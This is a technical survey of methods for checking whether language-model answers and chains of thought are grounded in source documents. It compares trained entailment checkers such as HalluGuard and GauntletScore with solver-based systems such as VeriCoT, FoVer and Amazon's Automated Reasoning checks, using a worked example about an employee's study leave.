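GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet accepted most elementary science claims whose evidence was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, accepted that the northern hemisphere gets the most sunlight in summer when the only evidence was that the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of the earth. The claim is true, but the passage doesn't support it. The test is sometimes too strict, though, because the missing evidence can be something most readers would take for granted, such as "a hemisphere of earth is a kind of place". The labels in MuSiQue are also questionable. One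 supposedly supported claim is that three carmakers opened American plants in 1981, but the passage gives 1981 as the date of export limits, not of the plants. Still, the NLI model was much less likely than the language models to accept a science claim on partial evidence.

Cheng and colleagues also studied how to find all the evidence. Before searching, a language model planned the queries by expanding the claim into a longer text, splitting it into facts, or, in what they call premise abduction, listing the premises needed to entail it. For Ana's entitlement, the premises would be a start date and a rule about length of service. The table shows the share of the necessary evidence that appeared in the top five results, averaged over four search methods.

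| Source | Claim alone | Expanded text | Split into facts | Listed premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 66.6% | 62.6% | 66.6% | 64.9% |
| WiCE (Wikipedia) | 61.6% | 53.3% | 59.0% | 56.8% |
| HotpotQA | 72.2% | 72.7% | 70.9% | 74.2% |
| MuSiQue | 62.0% | 68.4% | 60.6% | 69.6% |

The researchers call premise abduction the most promising method, but it helped only on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require a chain of facts from different documents. On Wikipedia claims, every kind of planning made the search worse. Adding a second round of search, in which the model read the first results, identified what was missing and wrote new queries, improved the results on average for every kind of planning.

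### Numbers, negation and shared wording

Godbole and Jia found that checkers rely on how much wording a claim shares with the source. A checker that does this will confuse "Ana may take study leave" with "Ana may not take study leave", because they differ by only one word. When unsupported claims in summaries and long answers repeated much of the source's wording, the checkers detected only about half of them. They also tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased the source heavily.

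Calculations are harder still for small checkers. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) turned school mathematics problems into 2,634 claims, half with the right result and half with a plausible wrong one. Their 1-billion-parameter checker was correct on 52.2% of the claims and a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck on 51.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate test on scientific claims, mistakes about negation or time made up 32.8% of their checker's errors. A current large model could easily do the arithmetic, and a system with a small checker can pass "27 months' service" to a calculator instead.

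Comparing the figures in a claim with those in the source is not enough, because a figure can follow from the source without appearing in it, as "27 months" can from Ana's record. GauntletScore, a commercial checker, has a rule that compares figures this way. In a test on 29,320 claims, the rule rejected 107 supported claims and caught only 29 unsupported ones.

### From CoNLI to HalluGuard

*Chain of Natural Language Inference for Reducing Large Language Model Ungrounded Hallucinations* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential early design that used GPT-4 with no special training. GPT-4 compared each sentence of an answer with the source. When a sentence passed, another program picked out the names and other specific items in it, and GPT-4 checked these one at a time. The sentence counted as grounded only if it passed every check. Lei, Li and colleagues added the second stage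 because GPT-4 sometimes overlooked details when it judged a whole sentence.

CoNLI averaged an F1 of 0.818 on four human-labelled datasets. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both missed errors and false alarms lower it. AlignScore, a much smaller trained model, scored 0.695 with its threshold at 0.5, but 0.773 when the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on the test data. More than half of the gap therefore came from the choice of threshold, which a real user would have to make without the test labels.

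In *Developing a Reliable, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to label training data for smaller models because Microsoft engineers had found it too slow and expensive to check live traffic. They also found that only 5% of the hallucinations in a sample of 34 summaries introduced a new name or other entity, so a checker that looked only for new entities would miss nearly all the hallucinations.

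*HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) describes a small checker with 4 billion parameters. To build its training data, the researchers had a large model write one claim about each of 86,024 web documents. Half of the claims were grounded in the document, a quarter contradicted it and a quarter added something to it. A 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter model then each labelled every claim and justified the label. After filtering out doubtful cases, the researchers trained the checker to prefer the 32-billion-parameter model's responses to the smaller model's.

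HalluGuard scored 75.7% on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 human-labelled datasets. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 73.8% before it was trained as a checker. Writing out its reasoning made more difference than this training, since HalluGuard's score fell to 67.6% without it.

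Its results on one of the datasets, RAGTruth, show what such a score means in use.

| | HalluGuard flagged it | HalluGuard accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsupported claim** | 984 | 282 |
| **Supported claim** | 1,396 | 13,649 |

HalluGuard caught 78% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the supported ones. But supported claims were about twelve times as common, so 59% of its flags were false alarms. If the model being checked made fewer unsupported claims, an even larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

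### The best results in 2026

The highest published average on LLM-AggreFact in November 2026 was 79.5%. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) reached it by splitting each claim into parts and querying up to three models from different providers. Evidence against a claim counts only if two of the models agree. A single 27-billion-parameter model, nimble-v4-max, scored almost exactly the same. The best checker that Godbole and Jia tested in January 2025 had scored 77.4% on the development data, so progress has been slow.

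On average, GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. Its results depended heavily on the material. It wrongly flagged 4% of supported claims in REVEAL, which consists of steps from reasoning chains, but 35% in a set of one-sentence news summaries that paraphrase their sources.

Much larger models used as judges do no better on the main score. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) gave 495 claims from the same collection to GPT-6 Astra and to Jev, a cheap model that returns a label and a probability instead of text. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.8% and Jev 73.3%, although GPT-6 Astra cost 187 times as much. GPT-6 Astra was safer, accepting 14% of the unsupported claims compared with 23% for Jev. The prompt told GPT-6 Astra not to write out its reasoning, and on most claims it used none internally, so it might do better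 if it reasoned more.

Part of GPT-6 Astra's shortfall probably comes from errors in the labels and from real disagreement about what counts as support, since a model this capable is unlikely to misunderstand a quarter of these short claims. When Wang and colleagues examined 20 summaries on which GPT-4 and human annotators disagreed, they attributed 11 errors to the annotators and 9 to GPT-4. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small study of a chatbot for student policies, GPT-5.4 and human raters gave almost the same average score for groundedness but agreed only moderately on individual answers (a kappa of 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

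*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) warns that using a model as judge can also be circular when the judge and the model that wrote the answer belong to the same family. If both learned that employers usually require a manager's approval, the judge may not detect that Ana's employer has no such rule on record.

### False alarms in a 20-step chain

Small error rates add up over a long chain. Suppose a checker wrongly flags a correct step with probability *f*, and its errors are independent. The chance that it flags at least one step in a correct chain of *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With *f* = 5% and *n* = 20, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, so the checker would pass only about 36% of correct chains.

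| False-alarm rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 4% (GauntletScore on REVEAL) | 18% | 56% | 87% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 9.3% (HalluGuard on RAGTruth) | 39% | 86% | 99% |
| 18.1% (GauntletScore, average) | 63% | 98% | over 99.9% |

To keep the chance of a false flag in 20 steps below 5%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.26%.

Real errors are not independent. If the search misses the leave rule, every step that depends on the rule may be flagged. False flags then cluster in fewer chains, so the chance that a given chain has at least one is lower than 64%. With a 5% false-flag rate per step, the average is still one false flag per correct 20-step chain.

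Raising the standard for a flag, for example by requiring two checkers to agree, reduces false alarms but misses more errors. If each checker had a 5% false-alarm rate and their errors were independent, the joint rate would be 0.25%, and only 5% of correct 20-step chains would receive a false flag. But if each caught 77% of bad steps, the two-checker rule would catch only 59%. In practice, checkers tend to make mistakes on the same claims, so the benefit is smaller. On a sample of claims, requiring two models to agree lowered GauntletScore's false-alarm rate by only 2.7 points compared with its strictest model alone, and lowered the share of unsupported claims it caught by 2.0 points.

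### A prediction instead of a derivation

This kind of check is informal because its label is a prediction, made by an NLI model that learned to estimate probabilities from examples. A derivation, by contrast, lists the premises and the rule that justifies each step, so anyone can verify it without trusting whoever produced it. HalluGuard adds a written justification, and GauntletScore records every model's answer. These additions help a reviewer find mistakes, but they are also generated text and predictions rather than derivations.

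An NLI model's labels also need not obey the laws of logic. If *A* entails *B* and *B* entails *C*, then *A* entails *C*, but the model can accept the first two entailments and reject the third. It can also give different verdicts on two sentences that mean the same thing. Soundness, meaning that every claim a check accepts follows from the text, therefore has to be measured on each new kind of text. Godbole and Jia compared two checkers with similar overall accuracy and found that on 5 of 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by either were flagged by both.

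The method's advantage is that it works on ordinary language. A logic solver needs somebody or something to translate the handbook and the chain into formulas first. An NLI model can compare "Anyone with 12 months' service may take 10 days' study leave" directly with "Staff who have been here a year get two working weeks to study". It can also handle a rule that requires "reasonable notice", which has no obvious formula. The method can be very cheap, too. Jev checked claims for about five cents per thousand.

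## Checking a chain of thought with a logic solver

After a language model translates the premises and the claim into formulas, a logic solver can supply the derivation that a trained checker lacks. VeriCoT (Feng et al., November 2025) applies this method to chains of thought about tax law, medicine and small invented worlds. Feng and colleagues describe it as the first system of its kind for chains outside mathematics and code.

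VeriCoT uses a solver called Z3, which takes a set of formulas and searches for a situation in which all of them are true. If there is one, the set is satisfiable. Z3 can also test entailment, because a set of premises *S* entails a formula *F* exactly when *S* and ¬*F* together are unsatisfiable, meaning that no situation makes the premises true and *F* false. Two queries, one on *S* with ¬*F* and one on *S* with *F*, therefore determine whether the premises entail *F*, contradict it, or do neither. *FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025), another solver-based checker, runs both queries for every conclusion.

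| *S* with *F* | *S* with ¬*F* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | *S* entails *F* |
| Unsatisfiable | Satisfiable | *S* contradicts *F* |
| Satisfiable | Satisfiable | *S* does neither |
| Unsatisfiable | Unsatisfiable | *S* is itself inconsistent |

Z3 also handles arithmetic, so it can verify that 27 months is at least 12. It doesn't always return a result, and in the experiments by Pei and colleagues it timed out in about 1% of cases.

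### The tests in order

VeriCoT keeps a set *A* of accepted formulas, which is empty at the start. It takes the steps of a chain one at a time and does the following:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula *F*. If it still fails after several attempts, VeriCoT records the step as **untranslatable** and moves on.
2. The solver tests whether *A* ⊨ ¬*F*. If so, VeriCoT records a **contradiction** and moves on.
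3. The solver tests whether *A* ⊨ *F*. If so, the step passes and *F* joins *A*.
4. If *A* does neither, a language model proposes premises *P* from the question, the source document or common sense. VeriCoT discards any that contradict *A*. If *A* and *P* together entail *F*, the step passes, and both *P* and *F* join *A*. If they don't, VeriCoT records the step as **ungrounded**.

The chain as a whole is valid only if every step passes.

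The translating model must first try to express each step in symbols from earlier steps, and may declare new ones only if that fails. Without this rule, it might write "service" in one formula and "employment" in the next. Z3 would treat these as unrelated and find no connection between the steps.

VeriCoT looks for statements in the document only when a step needs them, instead of translating the whole document in advance. This saves a lot of work if the document is long, but the contradiction test can then use only the statements that earlier steps have brought in.

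### Ana's chain as formulas

To put Ana's chain into formulas, we number the months from January 2024, so March 2024 is month 3 and June 2026 is month 30. Let start(*x*) be the month in which *x* started, let service(*x*, *t*) be the months of service *x* has in month *t*, and let leave(*x*, *t*) be the days of study leave *x* may take in month *t*.

| Step | Formula | Premise that the step needs | Source of the premise | Result |
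|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana started in March 2024 | start(ana) = 3 | start(ana) = 3 | Staff record | Passes |
| She has 27 months' service | service(ana, 30) = 27 | For all *x* and all *t* ≥ start(*x*), service(*x*, *t*) = *t* − start(*x*) | Common sense | Passes |
| Her manager must approve | approval(ana) | Study leave needs a manager's approval | None | Ungrounded |
| So she may take 10 days | leave(ana, 30) = 10 | For all *x* and *t*, if service(*x*, *t*) ≥ 12, then leave(*x*, *t*) = 10 | Leave rule | Passes |

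In this example, the accepted set alone doesn't settle any of the four steps, so they all go on to the premise stage. For Ana's start date, the premise and the step are the same formula, which is harmless because the staff record contains it. The premise about length of service contains the assumption that Ana has worked without a break. VeriCoT lists its premises, so a reader can see this assumption and object to it. The final step doesn't use the formula about approval, but VeriCoT would still reject the chain and identify the faulty step.

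A solver can also accept a step whose details differ from the source. In the Charlie example, the document's rule covers children under 21 who live with a parent, but the chain's version covers only those "18 or younger". The solver derives the narrower rule from the wider one because everyone aged 18 or younger is under 21.

Suppose the second step of Ana's chain puts her service at 8 months. The accepted set contains her start date but no rule for turning dates into lengths of service, so the step passes the contradiction test. If the model then proposes that rule, the rule and the start date together give 27 months. Because they do not entail 8, VeriCoT records the step as ungrounded, even though the staff record contradicts it. A user would then look for a missing source instead of correcting the figure.

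This happens in one of Feng and colleagues' published examples. In the puzzle, the mouse eats the tiger and the rabbit eats the dog. According to one step, the mouse eats the tiger and "no other eating relationships exist". The fact about the rabbit contradicts this, but VeriCoT labels the step ungrounded.

### Why consistency is weaker than groundedness

*VeriCoT* uses the phrase "logical consistency checks" in its subtitle, but its entailment test is stricter than a consistency check. A claim is consistent with a knowledge base *K* when *K* does not contradict it. If *K* is itself consistent, everything grounded in it is also consistent with it. But whenever *K* leaves a question open, some claims are consistent with *K* without being grounded in it. "Her manager must approve" and "Nobody needs to approve" contradict each other, yet each is consistent with the two statements about Ana.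 A consistency check would accept a chain that contained either. If a knowledge base leaves ten independent yes-or-no questions open, all 2^10 (1,024) combinations of answers are consistent with it, but only one is entirely true.

Adding statements to *K* can make a consistency check reject claims it used to accept, and a groundedness check accept claims it used to reject. With an empty *K*, a consistency check accepts every claim that doesn't contradict itself, while a groundedness check accepts only logical truths such as "Ana either started in March or did not". The two checks agree on every claim only if *K* settles every question in its domain. A consistency check is therefore least useful when the documents cover little, which is also when a model has the most gaps to fill.

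One of the examples Feng and colleagues use to explain VeriCoT treats an unsupported step as a contradiction. They write that if the chain had put Charlie's age in 2023 at "at most 15", VeriCoT would report a contradiction with the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. But in their formulas, that premise gives age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18, and an age of 14 satisfies both limits. A contradiction would also require a lower limit, such as the premise that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year minus 1, which would make Charlie at least 17. With only the upper limit, a consistency check would accept the step, and the entailment test would reject it.

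*Eidoku* (Miya, 2025) describes hallucination as a failure of "structural consistency", but its method also penalizes missing support. A trained model estimates the probability *e* that the previous step entails the new step and the probability *k* that the two contradict each other. The logical part of the penalty is α(1 − *e*) + β*k*. A step that is clearly neither entailed nor contradicted gets a penalty of α, and a clear contradiction gets α + β. A pure consistency check would set α to zero. In one example, the context links A to B and B to C, and a model adds that A is a fish. Nothing in the context contradicts this, but the method is meant to reject it because nothing connects A to fish.

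### Premises that the model supplies

If the premise stage lets a model propose any premise consistent with the accepted set *A*, the entailment test can end up accepting exactly the steps that a consistency test would. For any formula *F* consistent with *A*, the model can propose *F* itself as a premise, and *A* together with *F* entails *F*. VeriCoT is stricter only to the extent that its premises come from the question, the document or common sense, which the solver cannot check.

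For example, a model that has to support the step about Ana's manager could propose "Study leave needs a manager's approval" and label it common sense. The premise is plausible and contradicts nothing, so the solver would derive the step from it, and the step would pass.

Something similar happened in a chain about American tax law that Feng and colleagues reproduce. The source text is a single sentence stating that section 3306(c)(1) "applies to agricultural labor". One step of the chain claims that the section covers all agricultural labor. To support it, the model supplied a premise, labelled as common sense, that the section covers anyone who performs such labor. The premise and the step are identical when written as formulas, and the step passed. But the scope of a tax provision isn't common sense, and a section can apply to a kind of work by exempting it. The model later revised the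 chain because of a fault in another step, and the revised version passed every test while still relying on the same premise.

Feng and colleagues recognize the problem and use a language model to judge premises. If a premise supposedly comes from the document, the model checks whether the document supports it. If it supposedly comes from common sense, the model checks whether it is acceptable given the context and the step. They also check whether the step needs each common-sense premise.

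| Share of premises that the judge approved | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document premises that the document supports | 96.4% | 87.3% | 93.5% |
| Common-sense premises that are acceptable | 90.5% | 93.0% | 83.9% |
| Common-sense premises that the step needs | 77.4% | 81.1% | 77.0% |

ProofWriter consists of puzzles about small invented worlds, such as the one with the mouse and the rabbit. BioASQ pairs biomedical questions with abstracts of research papers, and SARA contains questions about tax law.

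The researchers take these rates as evidence that the premises are good. But the rates measure approval by a language model, not by people, and this judge may share the mistaken assumptions of the model that proposed the premises. Even by the judge's verdicts, about one in eight of the document premises in BioASQ lacked support. If such failures were independent, 42% of chains that use four document premises would contain at least one unsupported premise.

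The judge's decision is a prediction, like those of trained entailment models, so VeriCoT derives its results from premises that it has accepted informally. This is still better than predicting the whole verdict, because the judge only has to assess one short sentence at a time, and a person can do the same. Someone in Ana's personnel office who saw "Study leave needs a manager's approval" listed as a common-sense premise would know at once whether the employer has that rule.

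Other systems restrict the premises by rule. FoVer also lets a model add "common knowledge", but it stops with an error if the model adds the conclusion itself. Pei and colleagues never saw this happen in their experiments. The rule catches only exact repetition, so it would miss a general premise about all study leave. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) forbids premises that come from the claim under test. Otherwise, when a user asks "Is it true that Ana's manager must approve?", a model could cite the question as evidence for the answer. *NSF-CoT* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, 2026) translates the supplied facts as well as the steps, and estimates which of those facts the model relied on when it wrote each step.

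### What happens after a flagged step

The algorithm printed in Feng and colleagues' paper excludes contradicted and untranslatable steps from the accepted set. But it adds ungrounded steps, along with any premises the model proposed for them, so later steps can build on them.

Suppose Ana's chain continued, "So she cannot start until her manager has signed." With the approval step in the accepted set, this new step could pass, even though it is an inherited hallucination. Passing it keeps one error from being counted twice, and the chain fails anyway. But a pass means only that the step follows from what came before, so software that showed a tick beside every passing step would mislead Ana about this one.

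An ungrounded step in the accepted set can also cause VeriCoT to reject correct steps. If another page of the handbook stated that study leave needs nobody's approval, and a later step repeated this, VeriCoT would report that step as a contradiction. The effect is worse if the ungrounded step conflicts with a premise added at the same time. In the version with 8 months' service, the accepted set would contain the start date, the rule that yields 27 months and the claim of 8 months. This set is inconsistent, so it entails the negation of every later step. Because VeriCoT tests for contradiction before entailment, it would reject all later steps, even the correct ones.

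It isn't clear that the software follows the printed algorithm here. If the rabbit and the mouse are different animals, the claim that only the mouse eats anything contradicts the rabbit eating the dog. Feng and colleagues include both formulas in a summary of this example, yet they report that all three later steps passed. In their full listing, the fact about the rabbit appears only as a comment, which a solver ignores. The results for the later steps don't settle the matter either. One of those steps' formulas means "If the mouse is big, and everything big visits the rabbit, then the mouse visits the rabbit." This is true in every situation, so any consistent set of formulas entails it, with or without the flagged step. It is also a mistranslation, because it doesn't establish that the mouse visits the rabbit, which the chain was meant to show.

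A safer rule would keep ungrounded steps out of the accepted set and mark any later step that depends on them. LogicTrack comes closer to this by checking each step while the model is still writing. A conclusion becomes available to later steps only after its own step has passed, and if a step fails, the model writes it again. Passing depends on a score, however:

score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

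Fidelity is 1 if the premises are acceptable and consistent, and 0 otherwise. Verification is 1 if the premises entail the conclusion, 0 if they contradict it, and a value in between if the solver finds neither. Hu, Yang and colleagues give partial credit when the solver finds neither because it may have been unable to decide. If the threshold is low enough, an unsupported conclusion can still be added to the accepted set.

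### How often chains pass, and how often their answers are right

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on 400 ProofWriter puzzles, 340 BioASQ questions and 367 SARA questions. Judging the premises is optional. When they selected chains for training, they required the judge's approval in addition to passing the solver's tests, so the pass rates below probably reflect the solver's tests alone.

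| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains that passed | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Correct answers among chains that passed (precision) | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Correct answers among all chains (task accuracy) | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Correct answers among rejected chains | 61% | 80% | 79% |

The last row follows from the published figures. On ProofWriter, 75.8% of all chains had a correct answer, and 42.5% both passed and had a correct answer. The remaining 33.3% with correct answers must be among the 54.8% that VeriCoT rejected, so about 61% of the rejected chains (33.3 / 54.8) had a correct answer. The same calculation gives 60.1 / 74.7 for BioASQ and 66.8 / 84.8 for SARA.

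The researchers call a pass a strong predictor of a correct answer. This holds on ProofWriter, where chains that passed were correct more often than chains that did not, by 33 percentage points. The gap is only 4 points on BioASQ and 8 on SARA. Only about 86 BioASQ chains and 56 SARA chains passed, so gaps of this size could be due to chance. Filtering answers to SARA's tax questions with VeriCoT would have discarded a correct answer to two thirds of the questions.

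The puzzles suit a solver better because their sentences are short and unambiguous, and together contain every fact needed for the answer. Yet 11 of the roughly 181 ProofWriter chains that passed had wrong answers. A valid derivation from a puzzle's own rules cannot end in a wrong answer, so these cases must involve a faulty translation, a premise that the puzzle doesn't support or a mistake in the answer key.

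The study compared VeriCoT with three other methods. Explanation-Refiner, an earlier system, repeatedly translates and repairs an explanation using a theorem prover. Direct translation turns each step into a formula in a single pass, and requires entailment for steps the model labels as inferences but only consistency for steps it labels as facts. The third method is VeriCoT without the premise stage. Each cell gives the share of chains that passed, followed by the share of passing chains that had correct answers.

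| Method | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriCoT | 45.2%, 94.1% | 25.3%, 84.3% | 15.2%, 87.0% |
| Explanation-Refiner | 14.8%, 83.3% | 1.5%, 80.0% | 6.8%, 92.0% |
| Direct translation | 10.0%, 96.1% | 5.9%, 72.2% | 4.8%, 94.1% |
| VeriCoT without premises | 3.3%, 100% | 2.9%, 57.1% | 0.6%, 50.0% |

VeriCoT passed far more chains than the other methods. Its precision was not always the highest, but some of the other methods' percentages are based on very few chains. Explanation-Refiner passed about five in BioASQ, and VeriCoT without premises passed about two in SARA.

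Removing the premise stage cut the pass rate from 45.2% to 3.3% on ProofWriter and from 15.2% to 0.6% on SARA. Nearly all of VeriCoT's passes therefore depend on premises that a language model proposed. This is unsurprising, since people and models leave most of their premises unstated, but it makes the quality of the proposed premises much more important than the solver.

Precision in these tables is based on final answers, so it does not measure whether flagged steps were ungrounded or passed steps were grounded. Ana's chain has a correct answer and an invented step, so VeriCoT would be right to reject it, but this scoring would count the rejection as an error. Some of the rejected chains with correct answers presumably resemble hers. In others, VeriCoT may have mistranslated a good step or overlooked a premise in the document, and the published rates don't separate these cases. Some rejections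 concern harmless remarks. The tax chain failed because a formula could not express the aside that "there might be jurisdictional implications", although the answer did not depend on it.

The ProofWriter sample also left out every puzzle with the answer "unknown". The rules in these puzzles neither entail nor contradict the statement in question, so they would have tested most directly whether VeriCoT notices missing support. Feng and colleagues report that "ungrounded" was the most common reason for failure, but people would have to check the flagged steps against the sources to find out how often that label was correct.

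In ordinary chains of thought, before LogicTrack made any corrections, GPT-5-nano answered every ProofWriter question correctly, yet 24.6% of its steps failed the solver's check. Across the seven models that Hu, Yang and colleagues tested, the share of failed steps ranged from 25% to 65% on ProofWriter and from 33% to 55% on SARA. A model with a perfect score seems unlikely to have made real mistakes in a quarter of its steps, so many of these failures probably come from the translation into logic or from premises the model left unstated.

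### Other ways to check an argument

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) analyzes chains of thought formally without using a language model to translate them into logic. A program generated small hierarchies, such as one in which cats are carnivores and carnivores are not herbivorous, and turned them into simple English with a fixed grammar. GPT-3 and InstructGPT, its successor trained to follow instructions, were given examples in the same style and imitated it, so an ordinary parser could convert their steps back into formulas.

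The researchers then checked whether each step followed from earlier ones, took a single inference, and helped reach the answer. If the question is whether Fae the cat is herbivorous, "Fae is a mammal" follows but doesn't help. The models were good at writing steps that followed. Their main weakness was choosing among several valid steps, and a poor choice often left the proof unfinished. A groundedness check would not catch this fault, because every step is grounded.

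Saparov and He counted a proof as correct if an unbroken path of valid steps led from the premises to the conclusion, even if other steps were invalid. Ana's chain is correct by this standard because the step about her manager isn't on the path. That standard is enough for someone deciding whether to trust the answer. VeriCoT requires every step to pass, which suits someone who will read the whole chain and might act on any part of it.

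They also found that their strictest measure, which required the model to write out every inference, was not closely related to how often its answers were right. Measures that allowed skipped steps were more closely related. A solver can check reasoning that skips steps, since premises entail a conclusion no matter how many inferences lie between them, but the check fails if a necessary premise is missing. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a Z3 check with no premise stage, in which any unstated assumption or small leap makes a step fail.

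NLProofS (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) used ordinary sentences throughout. One trained model proposed proof steps, another scored how well each step followed from its premises, and a search algorithm assembled the highest-scoring proof. Like VeriCoT, it checked individual steps, but it relied on a trained model's predictions instead of a logic solver.

FoVer also uses a solver but checks less than VeriCoT. A language model translates a whole argument into one program, which separates the premises from the conclusion and adds definitions and common knowledge. Z3 then tests local validity by determining whether the conclusion follows. FoVer does not test groundedness, because it does not check whether the argument's own premises come from a source. It would treat "Her manager must approve" as one more premise.

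The evidence for FoVer is more direct. Pei and colleagues tested it on 200 puzzles from ProofWriter, including some whose answer was "unknown". Without added common knowledge, FoVer chose correctly between true, false and unknown in 95.5% of the 200 with GPT-4o and 94.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same models scored 43.5% and 54.5% when they reasoned in words. When the program ran, FoVer disagreed with the answer key only on puzzles marked "unknown" for which it found a definite answer. The researchers checked several of these by hand and found that FoVer was right.

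They also used REVEAL, a dataset in which people labelled whether the logic of model-written chains is correct. They took 120 questions from each of two sources and compared FoVer with asking the same model directly for a verdict. The table shows how often each method agreed with the human labels.

| Method | StrategyQA, GPT-4o | StrategyQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MuSiQue, GPT-4o | MuSiQue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
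|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 79.2% | 75.8% | 55.0% | 64.2% |
| FoVer without common knowledge | 50.8% | 53.3% | 70.0% | 71.7% |
| FoVer with common knowledge | 59.2% | 68.3% | 74.2% | 78.3% |
| FoVer with common knowledge, only programs that ran | 82.6% | 82.8% | 91.8% | 84.7% |

The solver agreed with people more often than the model did on MuSiQue, whose questions ask for specific facts, but less often on StrategyQA, whose questions are more abstract and ambiguous. This was mainly because 28% of GPT-4o's programs and 18% of Claude's failed to run on StrategyQA, and failed programs count as wrong.

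Adding common knowledge brought the solver closer to the human labels in all four columns, presumably because people also accept assumptions that an argument leaves unstated. On ProofWriter it lowered accuracy, from 95.5% to 89.5% with GPT-4o. Many of the puzzles contain rules that are false in the real world, so the added knowledge sometimes contradicted those rules and FoVer stopped with an error.

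## Errors in translating sentences into logic

When a solver such as Z3 proves that premises entail a conclusion, the proof applies to the formulas it was given, whether or not they mean the same as the sentences in the handbook and the chain of thought. A language model usually writes those formulas, and it predicts them as it does any other text.

Some failures are easy to detect. A solver rejects a formula with a missing bracket, and Feng and colleagues' VeriCoT records a step as untranslatable if repeated attempts to translate it fail. A well-formed formula with the wrong meaning is more dangerous. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Compilation* that Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, can verify that a statement is well formed but not that it states what the user intended. Singh, Cassel and colleagues (2026) warn in *VERGE* of "verified hallucinations",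 which arise when a solver correctly verifies the wrong statement.

### Two misreadings of the leave rule

The rule in Ana's handbook is "Anyone with 12 months' service may take 10 days' study leave." The variable *service* stands for a person's months of service, and *leave* stands for the number of days of study leave they may take. Ana has 27 months' service and her colleague Ben has 8. The table shows what happens to two steps under three readings of the rule.

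| Reading | Formula | "Ana may take 10 days" | "Ben may not take 10 days" |
|---|---|---|---|
| If (as written) | service ≥ 12 → leave = 10 | Passes, correctly | Fails, correctly |
| Only if | leave = 10 → service ≥ 12 | Fails, wrongly | Passes, wrongly |
| If and only if | service ≥ 12 ↔ leave = 10 | Passes, correctly | Passes, wrongly |

The "if and only if" reading is the hardest error to notice, because the check still accepts every correct step about an eligible employee. Tests that cover only people like Ana would never reveal it.

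This translation may not be an error. An employer who writes this rule probably means to exclude people with less service, but the exclusion isn't in the sentence, and newer staff might qualify for leave on other grounds listed on another page. Only the employer can settle which formula is right.

Reading "may take 10 days" as "takes 10 days" causes a different problem. The mistranslated rule is service ≥ 12 → taken = 10, where taken is the number of days a person actually takes. A solver would then derive that Ana takes 10 days, which the handbook doesn't support. If she took only 4, the correct step "Ana took 4 days" would contradict the rule. The correct step "Ana may take 10 days" would fail too, because its formula uses leave, which the rule no longer contains. But if the model also mistranslated "may take" in that step, the two mistakes would match and the step would pass, so the error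 could go unnoticed for a long time.

The opening illustration in Singh and colleagues' paper contains a similar error. The context states that all cats are mammals and that Felix is a cat. After a correction, the model rightly answers that "we cannot conclude that Felix barks". But the formula shown for this answer means that Felix does not bark, which the context doesn't entail. The answer still gets a perfect score.

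### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a solver-based tool called Automated Reasoning checks, which companies can attach to a chatbot that answers questions about their policies. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works.

The company first turns its policy document into logic. A program splits the document into passages, and a language model extracts variables and rules from each. Another program merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and combines the rules into one policy model.

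People can then review the result, though this is optional. They can read the rules in English generated from fixed templates, which avoids the risk of a language model misdescribing them. They can also write test questions with known answers, or have the solver generate test cases. According to *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a user guide from Amazon Web Services, the service also produces a "fidelity report" that scores how completely and accurately the rules represent the document, and links each rule to the statements it came from. A reviewer at Ana's company could use these tools to find out whether "if" had become "if and only if".

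When the chatbot answers a question, several language models (three in the published tests) independently translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver compares the translations by meaning instead of wording. Two formulas are equivalent when no situation makes one true and the other false, so "service is at least 12" matches "service is not below 12". By default, all the translations must support the same claim. The solver then tests that claim against the policy model and returns one of seven verdicts.

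| Verdict | Condition | Example, if *M* contains only the leave rule |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | *M* and *P* entail *C* | "Ana has 27 months' service, so she may take 10 days" |
| Invalid | *M* and *P* entail ¬*C* | "Ana has 27 months' service, so she may not take 10 days" |
| Satisfiable | *M* and *P* entail neither | "Ben has 8 months' service, so he may not take 10 days" |
| Impossible | *M* contradicts *P* | "As Ana has 27 months' service but may take no leave, she must wait" |
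| Translation ambiguous | Too few translations agree | "Ana gets 10 days", if the models disagree on whether she may take them or has taken them |
| No translations | The policy's variables cannot express the text | "Ana's manager must approve" |
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long | A very long answer |

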